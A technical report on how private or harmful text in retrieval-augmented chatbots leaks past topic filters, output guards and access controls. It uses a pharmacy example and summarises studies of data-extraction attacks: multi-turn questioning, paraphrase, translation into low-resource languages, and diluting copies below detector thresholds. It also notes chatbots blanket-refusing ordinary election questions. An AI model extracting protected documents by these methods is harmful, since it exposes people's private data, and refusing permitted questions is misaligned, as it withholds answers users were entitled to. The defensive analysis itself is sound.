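The input detector worked well on openly worded requests but poorly on disguised ones. Adding the output detector cut the remaining leakage by 51% to 72% for the first disguise and by 42% to 61% for the second. The second disguise still leaked up to 30.0%. The researchers never ran the output detector alone, so its separate effect is unknown. Even with both detectors, leakage from the original attacks still reached 10.0% on the medical texts.

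The Llama Guard row is the closest test here of the general problem. Llama Guard checks content for hazards, and a copied post about pensions is not a hazard, so leakage hardly changed. A topic filter that permits finance would presumably have done no better, but nobody tested one.

The output detector had the retrieved text and still missed a lot, possibly because of how it measured similarity. It used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the answer's words that match the source. Take an answer of $a$ words that contains a complete copy of a source of $s$ words, with no other matches. Recall is 1 and precision is $s/a$, which gives

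$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot 1\cdot (s/a)}{1+(s/a)}=\frac{2s}{a+s}$$

This score falls below the detector's threshold of 0.5 when $a$ is greater than $3s$. If the pharmacy's assistant copied a whole 100-word handbook passage into a 350-word answer, the score would be 0.44 and the answer would pass. Treating all the retrieved chunks as one long source doesn't help. An answer that copies exactly one of five equally long chunks has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, so it scores 0.33. A detector that used recall on each chunk would catch both answers.

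### Why an unwanted answer can look acceptable

Even with a good measure of copying, a check on the answer can miss copied material for several reasons. One is that the answer stays on a permitted topic. The assistant might write, "The leaflet advises caution, but many people take both tablets every day without trouble." The second half comes from the forum post, but the whole sentence is about medicines, so a topic filter passes it. Merging sources can even hide material from a denied topic. If the model adds one line from an election leaflet to ten sentences about painkillers, the dilution calculation applies to the answer as it does to a chunk.

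Another reason is that the check receives the answer without its source or the source's restrictions. "Anna Hale's blood test is on Tuesday at ten" is a helpful reminder if Anna Hale is asking, but a leak if her neighbour is. A check that uses only those words must give the same result in both cases. The handbook page poses the same problem, because "Check the patient's kidney function before starting treatment" could be the leaflet's sentence or the publisher's, and the wording doesn't show which.

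Rewording is a third reason the check misses copied material. LeakDojo's output detector would give the earlier paraphrase of the ticket, "Another customer, Hale, is being treated for a kidney condition," a score of 0.21 and let it through. Rewording can also happen unintentionally. A customer who writes in Polish will probably get a Polish answer, which might share no words with an English ticket apart from the name and the customer number.

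Finally, a check that judges answers one at a time can miss what they disclose together. A neighbour chats with the assistant about side effects. One answer mentions a customer in the same town who stopped taking the painkiller because of her kidneys. A later one mentions that she teaches at a school, and others that she is about to retire and has just moved house. No answer contains a name or an unusual phrase. But if each of the last three details fits one person in 20, independently of the others, then in a town of 8,000 people they fit

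$$8{,}000\times\left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^3=1$$

person on average, and the neighbour can probably work out who has the kidney problem.

An attacker can also accumulate copied wording over many questions. When Zhang and colleagues extended one attack from 500 to 6,000 questions, its coverage of the documents rose from 30.4% to 83.7%. However, LeakDojo counts an answer only if it reproduces a large part of a chunk, so it doesn't test whether harmless-looking fragments add up. They may, since an attacker in another test recovered far more hidden facts with three questions than with one.

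### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An answer may also be harmful without repeating any harmful source. An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from the English Wikipedia. They used Llama Guard 2 to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. Adding documents markedly changed the behavior of eight models, mostly for the worse. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

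To test whether Wikipedia supplied the harmful content, the researchers had Llama Guard 2 and Llama 3 70B judge the paragraphs as well, and counted a paragraph as unsafe if both judged it unsafe. By this standard, 94.7% of the sets of five paragraphs contained nothing unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
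|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but such documents were rare. For Llama 3 8B, 81.8% of the unsafe answers were generated from sets of documents that counted as safe. That share may be somewhat too high, because a paragraph counted as unsafe only if two judges agreed, which will leave some unsafe paragraphs in the safe group. Gemma's figures are misleadingly low. It refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text, so it may have seemed safe because it was bad at the task.

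An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when provided with safe documents, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model misused the documents. For example, it wrote a speech promoting climate change denial using an article that explained why people deny climate change and how to answer them. In other cases it added harmful information from its own training, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that the model doesn't refuse because a request to summarise sources looks unlike the examples that taught it to refuse, but they haven't tested this.

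The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the most robust of them changed very little, so the rates may well be lower now. Whether the model copied the harmful advice or produced it itself matters more than the rates. The pharmacy can remove the forum post if the model repeats it. But if the model reads the leaflet's warning and then writes "a short course of both should be fine" from its own knowledge, the store contains nothing to remove, and comparing the answer with the sources will find no copied words. The pharmacy therefore needs a check that judges whether the answer itself is harmful, even with a perfectly clean store, but this can't replace a check for copying.

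### Text that never passes the check

Some text reaches the user without going through the output check at all, or before the check has finished.

Source excerpts are the clearest example of copied material that an output check misses. As of June 2026, AWS still doesn't apply guardrails to the retrieved references in its standard query service. In the AWS console, a tester can select a footnote to see an excerpt of the source, open the raw text of the chunk, and follow a link to the file if it is in Amazon's storage service. Developers decide how much of this to display. If the pharmacy's website copies the console's layout, an output check could remove Anna Hale's name from the answer, but users could still open her ticket from the footnote.

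Other AWS pages describe a similar limit. AWS's *Include guardrails in your flow in Amazon Bedrock*, as of January 2026, allows a guardrail on a document-store step only if the step generates a response, not if it just returns search results. AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*, as of September 2026, describes denied topics and content filters for "model inputs and responses". A newer interface may be an exception, since AWS's *AgenticRetrieveBedrockGuardrailConfiguration*, as of June 2026, refers to a guardrail "applied during agentic retrieval". Before relying on it, a developer should plant a test sentence in a document and see whether the guardrail stops it.

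Streaming causes a different problem, because most chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, and a check that waits for the last word would make users wait too. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, as of April 2026, the default mode holds back each piece of the response until the guardrail has scanned it. In the optional asynchronous mode, the user gets each piece immediately while the scan runs in the background. Once the guardrail finds something inappropriate, it blocks the pieces that follow. It can't mask sensitive information in this mode.

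Even a short delay matters. If the model writes 20 words a second and the scan takes half a second, ten words are on the screen before the scan finishes, enough to show the ticket's entire nine-word sentence about Anna Hale's illness.

Microsoft's *Content streaming*, as of April 2026, describes the same choice. It recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, which would include the pharmacy, and for any application that can't take text back after displaying it. Even if an application can delete the text, the customer may already have read it. Developers need permission to change the content filters before they can switch to asynchronous filtering. They may want to switch for speed, and AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, as of June 2026, passes on users' advice to do so when answers from Microsoft's service arrive slowly and in big pieces.

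Holding text back isn't a complete solution. A guardrail that scans a response piece by piece could pass a name in one piece and an illness in the next, as it could with a support ticket split between two chunks. Whether this happens in a particular product depends on how much earlier text the guardrail rescans.

### Giving the check the sources and their labels

Many of these misses happen because the output check lacks information that the system already has. This information includes the list of retrieved chunks, and may include the user's identity and the rules that apply to each document. An operator can pass all of this to the check.

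Such a check could reuse the support score $s(c,a_i)$ from groundedness checks, which rates how strongly chunk $c$ supports sentence $a_i$. Let $P$ be the retrieved chunks whose facts this user may receive and $B$ the ones whose facts the policy bars. With a threshold $\tau$, the check blocks a sentence if

$$\max_{c\in B}s(c,a_i)\ge\tau \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{c\in P}s(c,a_i)<\tau$$

In words, the check blocks a sentence that a barred chunk supports and no permitted chunk supports. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.7 and the neighbour is asking. If the ticket supports the sentence about Hale's kidney condition at 0.90 and the leaflet supports it at 0.05, the check blocks the sentence. If Anna Hale is asking, her ticket moves from $B$ to $P$ and the same sentence passes. The forum post belongs in $B$ for everyone, so the check blocks advice that only the post supports. The handbook belongs in $P$ because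 the pharmacy is willing to share its facts, and a separate label makes the check look for copied word sequences. This is a sketch rather than a published design, and the scores are invented.

Current products supply some of the parts. NVIDIA's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, as of October 2026, explains how a developer can run the search and then pass the chunks and the question to the guardrail system. In NVIDIA's example, the chunks form one block of text with no information on who may read them, so the developer would have to add it. AWS returns only the chunks that the answer cites, each with its document's metadata, which could include a label such as "staff only". If the model used the ticket without citing it, a check built on the citations would never receive the ticket.

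This design addresses the first two reasons for a miss, because the verdict no longer depends on the answer's subject and can vary with the source and the user. It also does better than LeakDojo's output detector, which had the sources but no labels and so would block a long quotation from the leaflet as readily as one from the handbook.

Rewording remains a problem, though a smaller one, because the check now depends on the support score. If the leaflet mentions that some patients take both medicines under a doctor's supervision, an inaccurate scorer might count that as support for "you can take both" and let the forum post's advice through. Disclosure over several answers also remains possible unless the check receives the earlier answers, and even then the neighbour could start a new conversation. Harmful advice from the model's own knowledge needs a separate check, source excerpts must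 be checked too, and streaming has to wait for the result.

The largest remaining weakness is the labels. If the employee who uploaded the tickets never marked them as private, the check will treat Anna Hale's illness as a permitted fact and confirm that the answer reports it accurately. If the ticket is correctly labeled, the system could use the label earlier, by leaving the ticket out of the prompt so that the model can't copy from it.

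## What tests with filters in place have found

No published experiment appears to have measured how much document text still leaks into a RAG system's answers when a topic filter is in place. The evidence is therefore indirect, drawn from studies that used a topic filter but measured outcomes other than leaks, and from studies of how well other defences prevent leaks.

### The nearest tests of topic filters

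*CHSR-RRF* (2026) tested a RAG system for education that searches only documents whose curriculum labels fit the question. This rule works as a topic filter, although it checks labels, not text. Applying it before the search cut the study's leakage rate from 0.7596 to 0.1653. That rate covers the chunks the search returned, not the answers. The rule would also pass a harmful or private passage if its label fitted.

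Applying the same rule after the search gave a score of zero on every measure of retrieval quality. The search had already filled its eight places with other chunks, so the filter had nothing useful left to pass. The pharmacy could have the same problem if election leaflets took all the top places, because deleting them afterwards wouldn't bring in the painkiller's leaflet. For questions that span several subjects, only a version of the rule with looser limits found the right documents, and it had a higher leakage rate.

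*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a filter meant to keep an assistant strictly within the railway domain. It averages the cosine similarity between the question and the retrieved chunks, and rejects the question if the average is below 0.3. After the model has written an answer, the filter requires a similarity of at least 0.5 between the answer and the chunks.

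Neither check screens for unwanted content. If the pharmacy customer's question had similarities of 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 with the four chunks, the average would be 0.65 and all four would go to the model. The check on the answer even favours copying, because an answer that repeats a chunk word for word has a similarity of 1 with that chunk.

Liu and colleagues summarise a 2025 test by Byun and colleagues of a filter that stops questions about confidential business matters from reaching an outside language model. The filter caught 99.01% of such questions, but only 74.35% when they didn't name the project. It is meant to keep a company's information from its model provider, but a filter that checks customers' questions to protect stored documents could have the same weakness. The pharmacy's customer, for example, never mentions Anna Hale, and the search still returns her ticket.

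### Four defences in one test system

The most informative leak measurements come from a test system built by Liu and colleagues. It held 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. People wrote three factual questions about each document, and the simulated attacker never saw the questions. The search returned the three closest chunks. Liu and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-8B, checked its results with Phi-4-14B, and made less use of Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B.

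The researchers compared four defences:

- a policy filter that removes documents the user may not access;
- a relevance threshold that drops retrieved documents with a cosine similarity to the question below 0.5;
- a summary prompt that tells the model to answer briefly and in its own words;
- an output guard that deletes any run of eight words matching a protected source and keeps the rest of the answer.

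None of these is a topic filter. A topic filter would have had little to work with, because both collections contained protected documents.

In the main test of the output guard, the attacker asked three questions and adapted them to the replies. The table covers 40 retrieved documents, which contain 120 hidden facts in total.

| Defence | 20-token copying, Qwen3-8B | Facts recovered, Qwen3-8B | Facts recovered, Qwen2.5-3B |
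|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% | 40.8% |
| Output guard | 0.0% | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| Summary prompt and output guard | 0.0% | 39.2% | 14.2% |
| Policy filter and output guard | 0.0% | 22.5% | 18.3% |

The guard worked as designed, but the attacker still recovered 58 of the 120 facts from Qwen3-8B, compared with 72 without the guard. The 95% interval for the guarded figure (36.7% to 60.8%) overlaps with the interval for the unguarded figure, so the test doesn't show that the guard reduced fact recovery.

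With the guard on, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the facts after one question, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. The rise would have been more even if facts had simply accumulated with each question, so the attacker probably found an effective kind of question only on the third attempt. A test that stopped after two questions would have made the guard look very effective.

Some of those facts may have come from the model's training, since the attacker recovered 62.7% of the Wikipedia facts but 24.4% of the scientific ones, and Wikipedia is well represented in training data. Retrieval still accounts for much of what the attacker learned. In a separate test with seven questions and no guard, removing the source document lowered Qwen3-8B's fact recovery by 43.3 percentage points.

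The guard's design also affected how many copies it caught. In one attack on Qwen3-8B, a simpler version that didn't standardise text before comparing it missed 95.7% of the copies, while the version that did caught them all. When the attacker spread the copying over four turns, the guard that standardised text missed 2.6% of the copies from Qwen3-8B and 7.7% from Phi-4-14B. A version that tracked the whole conversation missed none.

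Shorter copies were more common. In another part of the study, 15.6% to 26.6% of answers contained a copied run of five tokens, even with both the policy filter and the guard running. The guard deleted text from 7.3% to 16.7% of answers to ordinary questions, depending on the model, but barely changed their quality scores.

### What human raters saw

Exact matching misses many reworded facts, so Liu and colleagues also had people rate answers from Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-14B. The table gives the share of answers that followed the source's wording closely and the share that disclosed a substantial part of its content. Each row covers 36 answers.

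| Defence | Close to the source's wording | Substantial content disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Output guard | 25.0% | 19.4% |
| Summary prompt | 61.1% | 30.6% |
| Summary prompt and output guard | 30.6% | 11.1% |

By this measure, the guard on average reduced the disclosure of content as well as copying, but its effect differed between the models. The number of answers that disclosed substantial content fell from 12 of 18 to 7 of 18 with Phi-4-14B, and from 6 to none with Qwen3-8B.

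The attacker recovered 48.3% of the facts from this same model, Qwen3-8B, despite the guard. The two results are compatible because the raters judged answers to two set prompts, while the attacker could change its questions after seeing the replies. A few short facts can also leak without a substantial part of the document leaking. For the pharmacy, one short fact is enough, such as Anna Hale's illness, which is two words long.

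### Asking the model to use its own words

The summary prompt is cheap to add, and Liu and colleagues made it the subject of their one planned statistical comparison. They wanted to know whether it reduced the number of facts that came from the retrieved document, as opposed to the model's training. So they measured fact recovery with the document present and with it removed, both with the summary prompt ($S$) and without it ($0$):

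$$\Delta=\left(F^{S}_{\text{present}}-F^{S}_{\text{removed}}\right)-\left(F^{0}_{\text{present}}-F^{0}_{\text{removed}}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the share of hidden facts recovered after three questions, and a negative $\Delta$ means the prompt helped. Over 80 documents, $\Delta$ was −0.4 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, with an interval from −8.3 to 7.5. For Phi-4-14B it was 0.0. The test found no benefit, but it can't rule out a modest one.

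The prompt did better in the seven-question test, where it lowered the copying attributable to the retrieved document by 36.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 28.7 points for Phi-4-14B. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's recovery of facts with answers at least four tokens long by 17.5 points after three questions, but this analysis was exploratory, and the corresponding drop for Phi-4-14B could be due to chance.

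A plausible explanation is that a model asked to use its own words can reword a sentence but has to repeat a name or date exactly. The prompt would then help with the handbook page, where only the wording is protected, but do little for the ticket.

### A relevance threshold compared with a topic filter

Of the four defences, the relevance threshold is the most like a topic filter, because both select chunks by how close their meaning is to a reference point. The user's question sets that point for the relevance threshold, and the operator's choice of example texts sets it for a centroid filter. The table shows what each should do if it works as designed and the topic filter permits only medicines.

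| Question | Retrieved chunk | Relevance threshold | Topic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the election | Election leaflet | Passes | Blocks |
| About the painkiller | Hay fever leaflet | Blocks | Passes |
| About the painkiller | Painkiller leaflet | Passes | Passes |
| About the painkiller | Forum post | Passes | Passes |

In the last two rows, neither filter separates the leaflet from the forum post. A relevance threshold is also weak against someone who asks directly for a protected document, because the question raises that document's similarity.

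Liu and colleagues tested the threshold with an attacker who asked up to seven questions. With the threshold in place, the source document reached the model in 46.2% of cases, down from 72.5%. Fact recovery fell by less, from 42.5% to 32.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 40.8% to 32.1% for Phi-4-14B, and hardly changed for the two smaller models.

The threshold also removed documents that ordinary users needed. Answer quality fell by 9.1 to 13.3 points across the four models, on a score that is less sensitive to answer length. Liu and colleagues report a similar outcome from an earlier test by Zeng and colleagues, in which a distance threshold reduced copying but an answer-quality score dropped from 0.39 to 0.13. A topic filter would probably harm ordinary answers less, since it removes only what the operator has ruled out, but for the same reason it would remove fewer protected documents on permitted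 subjects.

### Checking the question and redacting the answer

Several systems combine an input check that blocks extraction attempts with an output filter that removes personal data. Li and colleagues tested such a pair in their five-language audit. The 100 documents were workplace emails, medical notes, support tickets and legal excerpts, similar to what a business might store.

With both checks running, 7.5% of the documents containing names or addresses still leaked in response to questions in Arabic, and 17.5% in response to questions in Swahili. The intervals are wide, from 0% to 17.5% for Arabic and from 7.5% to 30.0% for Swahili, so the audit doesn't show that questions in Swahili caused more leaks than questions in Arabic.

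The researchers wrote the input check's instructions and examples in English. They tried to improve it for other languages in two ways, by translating each question back into English before judging it and by rewriting the instructions in the user's language. The table shows the share of extraction attempts that each version blocked.

| Language of the question | Instructions in English | Question translated back | Instructions in the user's language |
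|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Chinese | 97.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| German | 96.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Arabic | 96.3% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| Swahili | 76.7% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

Neither change helped in Swahili. Li and colleagues suspect that the original translation into Swahili had removed the signs of an extraction attempt, so translating back couldn't restore them. The main model could still answer because it had the retrieved document, which the input check lacked. This explanation fits the results, but the same model did the translating, judging and answering, so the test can't confirm it.

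They then gave the check the source document along with each of 17 leaking questions that had got past the version with instructions in the user's language. It blocked 15. That looks promising for a check that runs after the search, when the system has the retrieved chunks. But the researchers supplied the correct document themselves and tested no harmless questions, so adding the document may simply have made the check more likely to block any question. She and colleagues found that a single retrieved document can change a guardrail's decision.

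The audit provides little evidence about topic filters because neither check was based on subject. A topic filter that allowed support questions would probably have allowed a question about a support ticket in any of the five languages.

### Election blocks in public chatbots

The largest public trial of topic blocks has been in chatbots that search the web. In 2024, Microsoft and Google made their chatbots refuse questions about elections. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) call this "active" moderation, an extra layer on top of the model, and distinguish it from retraining the model. Microsoft's Copilot always refused with the same stock phrase, which appeared in a different element of the web page from ordinary answers.

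Romano, Stanusch and colleagues tested these blocks in July 2024 in *Chatbots*, an audit for the research group AI Forensics. They wrote 100 questions that a citizen might ask, half about the European Parliament election and half about the US presidential election. They translated the questions into nine other languages and put each version to Copilot twice. Copilot blocked 502 of 1,000 attempts about the European election and 542 of 1,000 about the American one. The share blocked varied widely by language.

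| Language | European election | US election |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| German | 28% | about 20% |
| Romanian | under 30% | 64% |

Swapping one name for the European Union for another also changed the block rate, by up to 19 percentage points across the five languages in that part of the test. This is consistent with a filter that relies partly on particular words.

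Google's Gemini was much more consistent, blocking 98 of 100 questions in a smaller manual test in five languages. The web version of ChatGPT had no comparable block. In one answer, it said that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, when five do.

Romano and colleagues count a block as a success because they regard refusing as safer than risking a wrong answer. But these were ordinary questions, and the citizen who asked whether voting was compulsory didn't get a correct answer either. Blocking a whole subject means accepting such false alarms, which the pharmacy could do for elections but not for medicines.

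Gemini's election block was also missing from its developer interface. The researchers sent ten English requests for campaign material to three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models through developer interfaces, and none of the 110 answers contained an election block. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, found the same difference before three German state elections. Gemini blocked election questions very effectively in the browser but answered them through the developer interface, and 45% to 60% of those answers were inaccurate. AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* quotes Google's reply that users normally reach Gemini through its app or website, where the blocks worked as intended. A pharmacy that builds its assistant on a developer interface therefore can't assume that the assistant will have the topic blocks of the vendor's own chatbot.

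The language gaps of 2024 may since have narrowed. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* put 22 questions to six chatbots in German and English. Gemini and Copilot declined the questions about the electoral process in both languages. Democracy Reporting International notes that across its studies of the 2024 European and 2025 German elections, both chatbots increasingly declined to answer. Because the test covered only German and English, it does not show whether Copilot also improved in Romanian, Greek, Dutch and Swedish, where it had blocked fewer than a third of the questions about the European election.

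### Input and output blocks in Chinese services

Chinese chatbots block politically sensitive questions under government rules, and some do so at several stages. Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, summarises a 2026 study of five services. At the input stage, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao each blocked the same questions in all five rounds of testing, in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Lantern says the input blocks were also identical from three international locations. Baidu's chatbot blocked almost nothing at the input and made 78.6% of its blocks at the output.

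Output blocks were far less regular. Of 349 questions that led to one, only 29 did so in all five rounds. Suppose every question had the same chance $p$ of an output block in each round, and the 349 are those with at least one block. Then

$$\frac{p^5}{1-(1-p)^5}=\frac{29}{349}\approx 0.083$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.61. The real chances surely differ between questions, but the calculation shows how far a single round could mislead a tester.

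Inconsistent results may come from the chatbot rather than the filters. A chatbot can word its answer differently each time, so an output filter with a fixed rule may receive different text in every round, while an input filter always receives the same question. The pharmacy should therefore run each test question several times when it measures an output filter. Consistent blocking by an input filter doesn't prove that the filter is accurate, since it can make the same mistake every time.

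Refusals by Chinese chatbots seem to carry over to other languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three of these chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and found almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. Many responses followed the official line instead of refusing, which suggests that training contributed to the results, so the test provides little evidence about separate filters.

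### Which results apply to topic filters

The table separates the evidence on topic filters from the evidence on other defences.

| Test | Topic filters | Other defences |
|---|---|---|
| *CHSR-RRF* | A limit by subject keeps many chunks out, and works much better before the search than after it | Not tested |
| Relevance threshold, Liu and colleagues | Comparable only in that both judge closeness of meaning | Withholds some protected documents and some useful ones |
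| Output guard and summary prompt, Liu and colleagues | Not tested | Can stop or reduce copying while facts still leak |
| Input check and output filter, Li and colleagues | Not tested | Protection varies with the language and the type of data |
| Election audits | Blocks can be nearly complete or patchy, depending on the product, language and interface | Not tested |
| Chinese services | Blocks on questions can be highly repeatable | Blocks on answers can vary from one round to the next |

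The *CHSR-RRF* result and the audits concern material outside the permitted subjects. None of the tests measures how often a topic filter passes unwanted text on a permitted subject, such as the forum post. The closest evidence on that is the LeakDojo test of Llama Guard 3. Liu and colleagues have released their test system, so other researchers could add a topic filter to it and measure the leaks directly.

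## Controls applied before the model writes

The model can't copy a passage it never receives, so an operator can prevent many leaks by acting before the model writes. The operator can remove or mask material before indexing it, limit what the search returns to each user, check every retrieved chunk, or rewrite the chunks before passing them to the model.

### Removing or masking material before indexing

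The pharmacy could first decide which sources the assistant needs. It could leave out the forum, since the leaflets cover the same medicines with better advice. It could replace the handbook page with a summary by its own pharmacist that keeps the facts but not the publisher's wording. It could run the support tickets through a personal-data detector and store only the masked versions. After these steps, the software would cut the documents into chunks and compute the embeddings.

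Masking whole documents before splitting them into chunks keeps the masking consistent across overlapping chunks. The "view source" panel also shows masked text, unless its link to the full file leads to the original.

Detectors miss some names and similar details, though. Liu and colleagues summarise a 2026 test by Zhu and colleagues in which a masking method left a leakage rate of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on questions about the Enron emails. Masking these details also reduced the search's recall, the share of relevant passages it finds, by up to 35%. This is probably because a question containing a name no longer matches a passage in which a placeholder has replaced that name. If the pharmacy's detector mistook a painkiller's brand name for a surname, customers who asked about the brand might not get its leaflet.

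Masked text is also the same for every reader, so Anna Hale can't look up her own appointment, and neither can the employee who handles her ticket. To serve them, the pharmacy would have to keep the originals and control who can search them.

Removing a document from the index takes more care than leaving it out from the start. Some vector databases only mark the document's chunks as deleted and keep their embeddings until someone rebuilds the index. Liu and colleagues report that Chakraborttii and colleagues (2026) partly reconstructed text from such embeddings, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.207 against the originals. This requires access to the index, which a customer doesn't get through a chat window but someone at a hosting company might have.

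### Access control inside the search

Because ranking by relevance ignores who may read a chunk, Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, add a permission condition to the search. For a user $u$ with a question $q$, it may return only the set

$$\{d\in D:\ \text{relevance}(q,d)>\theta\ \text{ and }\ P(u,d)=\text{permit}\}$$

Here $D$ is the document store, $\theta$ is the lowest acceptable relevance, and $P$ is the operator's policy. In practice this takes four steps:

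1. At indexing, the software attaches a label to every chunk, such as "public", "staff only" or "customer 40718".
2. When a user logs in, the system looks up who the user is and which labels that person may read.
3. The search ranks only the chunks with those labels.
4. The model receives the highest-ranked ones.

A visitor who hasn't logged in to the pharmacy's website would get chunks from the leaflet, the forum and the handbook, but not the ticket. If Anna Hale logs in, she can also get chunks from her own ticket.

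Arceo and Narsing tested the idea with three invented departments that shared one system, each with 100 documents. Users from one department asked 300 questions about another department's material. Without access control, 98% to 100% of these questions retrieved at least one forbidden chunk, and with it, none did. They also tried 90 questions with instructions meant to override the system's rules. Without access control, 62% to 80% of these retrieved forbidden chunks. None did with access control, because the search applies the access condition however the user words the question.

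Such high rates without access control are unsurprising, since every question was about documents the user wasn't allowed to read. The zeros are also to be expected, because a forbidden chunk can't get through if the labels are right and the software works. The test therefore mainly confirms that the software works. The extra delay was about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds to answer.

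*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which deals with the stored memories of AI agents, reports a similar result on a larger scale. An unrestricted search put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 prompts. When the system checked permissions before ranking, none of 200,000 prompts contained any.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared two ways to enforce permissions for 20 organisations sharing one store. In one design, application code filtered the results after the search, and in the other, the database applied the permission conditions during the search. Over 1,000 queries, leakage between organisations was 0.2% with the application code and zero with the database.

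The 0.2% is two queries, and a difference between two and zero could easily be chance. It also comes from a simulation of programming errors, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems leak. The better argument for the database is that application code can't skip a rule that the database enforces on every query. But Budigi and Sirigiri's sample query spells out the permission conditions, and a developer who writes such queries by hand could still forget a condition. The pharmacy should store the rule in the database as a policy that applies automatically.

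### Filtering after the search

Many systems search first and check permissions afterwards. In OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, documentation for a permission-checking system, the search collects candidate documents, the permission system checks whether the user may view each one, and only the permitted documents go to the model. Alternatively, the developer can request a list of the documents the user may read and keep only the candidates on it.

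Liu and colleagues warn against filtering after the search, citing a 2026 paper by Namboothiri in which this approach still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of base queries. But Arceo and Narsing measured zero leakage with the same approach, and the version in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* also kept every forbidden item out of the prompt. Namboothiri studied systems with several cooperating agents, so the leaks may have occurred because some component received the chunks before the permission check ran. An operator who filters after the search should find out what else receives the unfiltered results, such as a log file or another company's reranking service.

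A more certain drawback is that filtering leaves out some permitted documents. Arceo and Narsing measured how many of the right chunks remained in the top five after filtering, as the store grew.

| Chunks in the store | Recall after filtering |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Recall fell in exact proportion to the store's growth, which suggests that other departments' chunks matched the questions about as well as the permitted ones. The drop is probably smaller in real stores, but a system that filters this way can still leak nothing and retrieve too little permitted text to be of much use.

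The usual remedy is to fetch more chunks than the model needs. Suppose the model needs $k$ chunks and the system fetches $\alpha k$. As *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) sets out, the filter leaves too few chunks exactly when the forbidden share $h$ of the fetched chunks satisfies

$$h>1-\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

If the pharmacy needs four chunks and fetches twelve, $\alpha$ is 3, and the model gets fewer than four when more than eight of the twelve are forbidden. The average share of forbidden chunks is a poor guide to whether enough will remain, because the share can vary widely between questions. A typical question might bring up one ticket among twelve chunks, while a question about kidney disease might bring up ten and leave the model with two chunks. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, filtering after the search did not reduce recall, because the search fetched 20 items and there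 were only eight distracting ones.

Filtering inside the index avoids this shortage but can take longer to reflect a change. If an employee marks a ticket as private, some copies of the index may still return it until they receive the new label. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* notes that this delay depends on the database's settings, whereas a check after the search can consult the current permission record. An operator can use both, as Arceo and Narsing do in their software.

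### Missing and wrong labels

All of these results assume correct labels. To test the effect of labelling errors, Liu and colleagues removed or changed the labels of one in eight restricted documents in their test system. A system that "fails open" treats an unlabelled document as permitted, and one that "fails closed" treats it as forbidden. The table gives the range across four models. The last column is a word-matching score for ordinary questions.

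| Labels | Restricted documents let through | Restricted documents copied (20 tokens) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 0% | 0.250–0.369 |
| Missing, fails open | 12.5% | 9.4–12.5% | 0.252–0.369 |
| Missing, fails closed | 0% | 0% | 0.226–0.349 |
| Wrong | 12.5% | 0–12.5% | 0.241–0.350 |

When the system failed open, the models copied from at least three quarters of the documents that got through, so a missing label could easily lead to a leak. Failing closed prevented these leaks and lowered answer quality by only about 0.02. At the pharmacy, failing closed would keep an unlabelled leaflet from customers until someone labelled it, which is much easier to put right than a disclosed illness. Failing closed doesn't help if an employee has marked a private ticket "public".

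One alternative to the tedious work of labelling is to have a model infer permissions. Liu and colleagues report on ARBITER, a 2025 system by Lorenzo and colleagues that uses AI to filter by a user's role. It was right on 85% of 389 queries, so it made about 58 mistakes. Its F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple static filter. A model could still be useful for suggesting labels for an employee to confirm.

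### Permitted documents with unwanted text

Access control doesn't check the content of documents that a user is allowed to see. The forum post is correctly labelled "public", so the search will return it to anyone who asks about the two medicines. The pharmacy could relabel the post "staff only", but somebody would first have to read it and recognise the bad advice.

It also can't stop authorised users from receiving protected wording. The pharmacy wants customers to learn what the handbook page contains, so the search has to return the page, and the model may then copy it. Liu and colleagues measured this with documents the assistant was not allowed to quote. Some were off limits to the user, while others could still support an answer. Without any control, four models copied at least 20 tokens in 64.1% to 89.1% of cases. A policy filter that removed the off-limits documents cut this to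 between 29.7% and 46.9%. The remaining copying came from documents that users were allowed to draw on, and it stopped only when the researchers added an output guard against copied word sequences.

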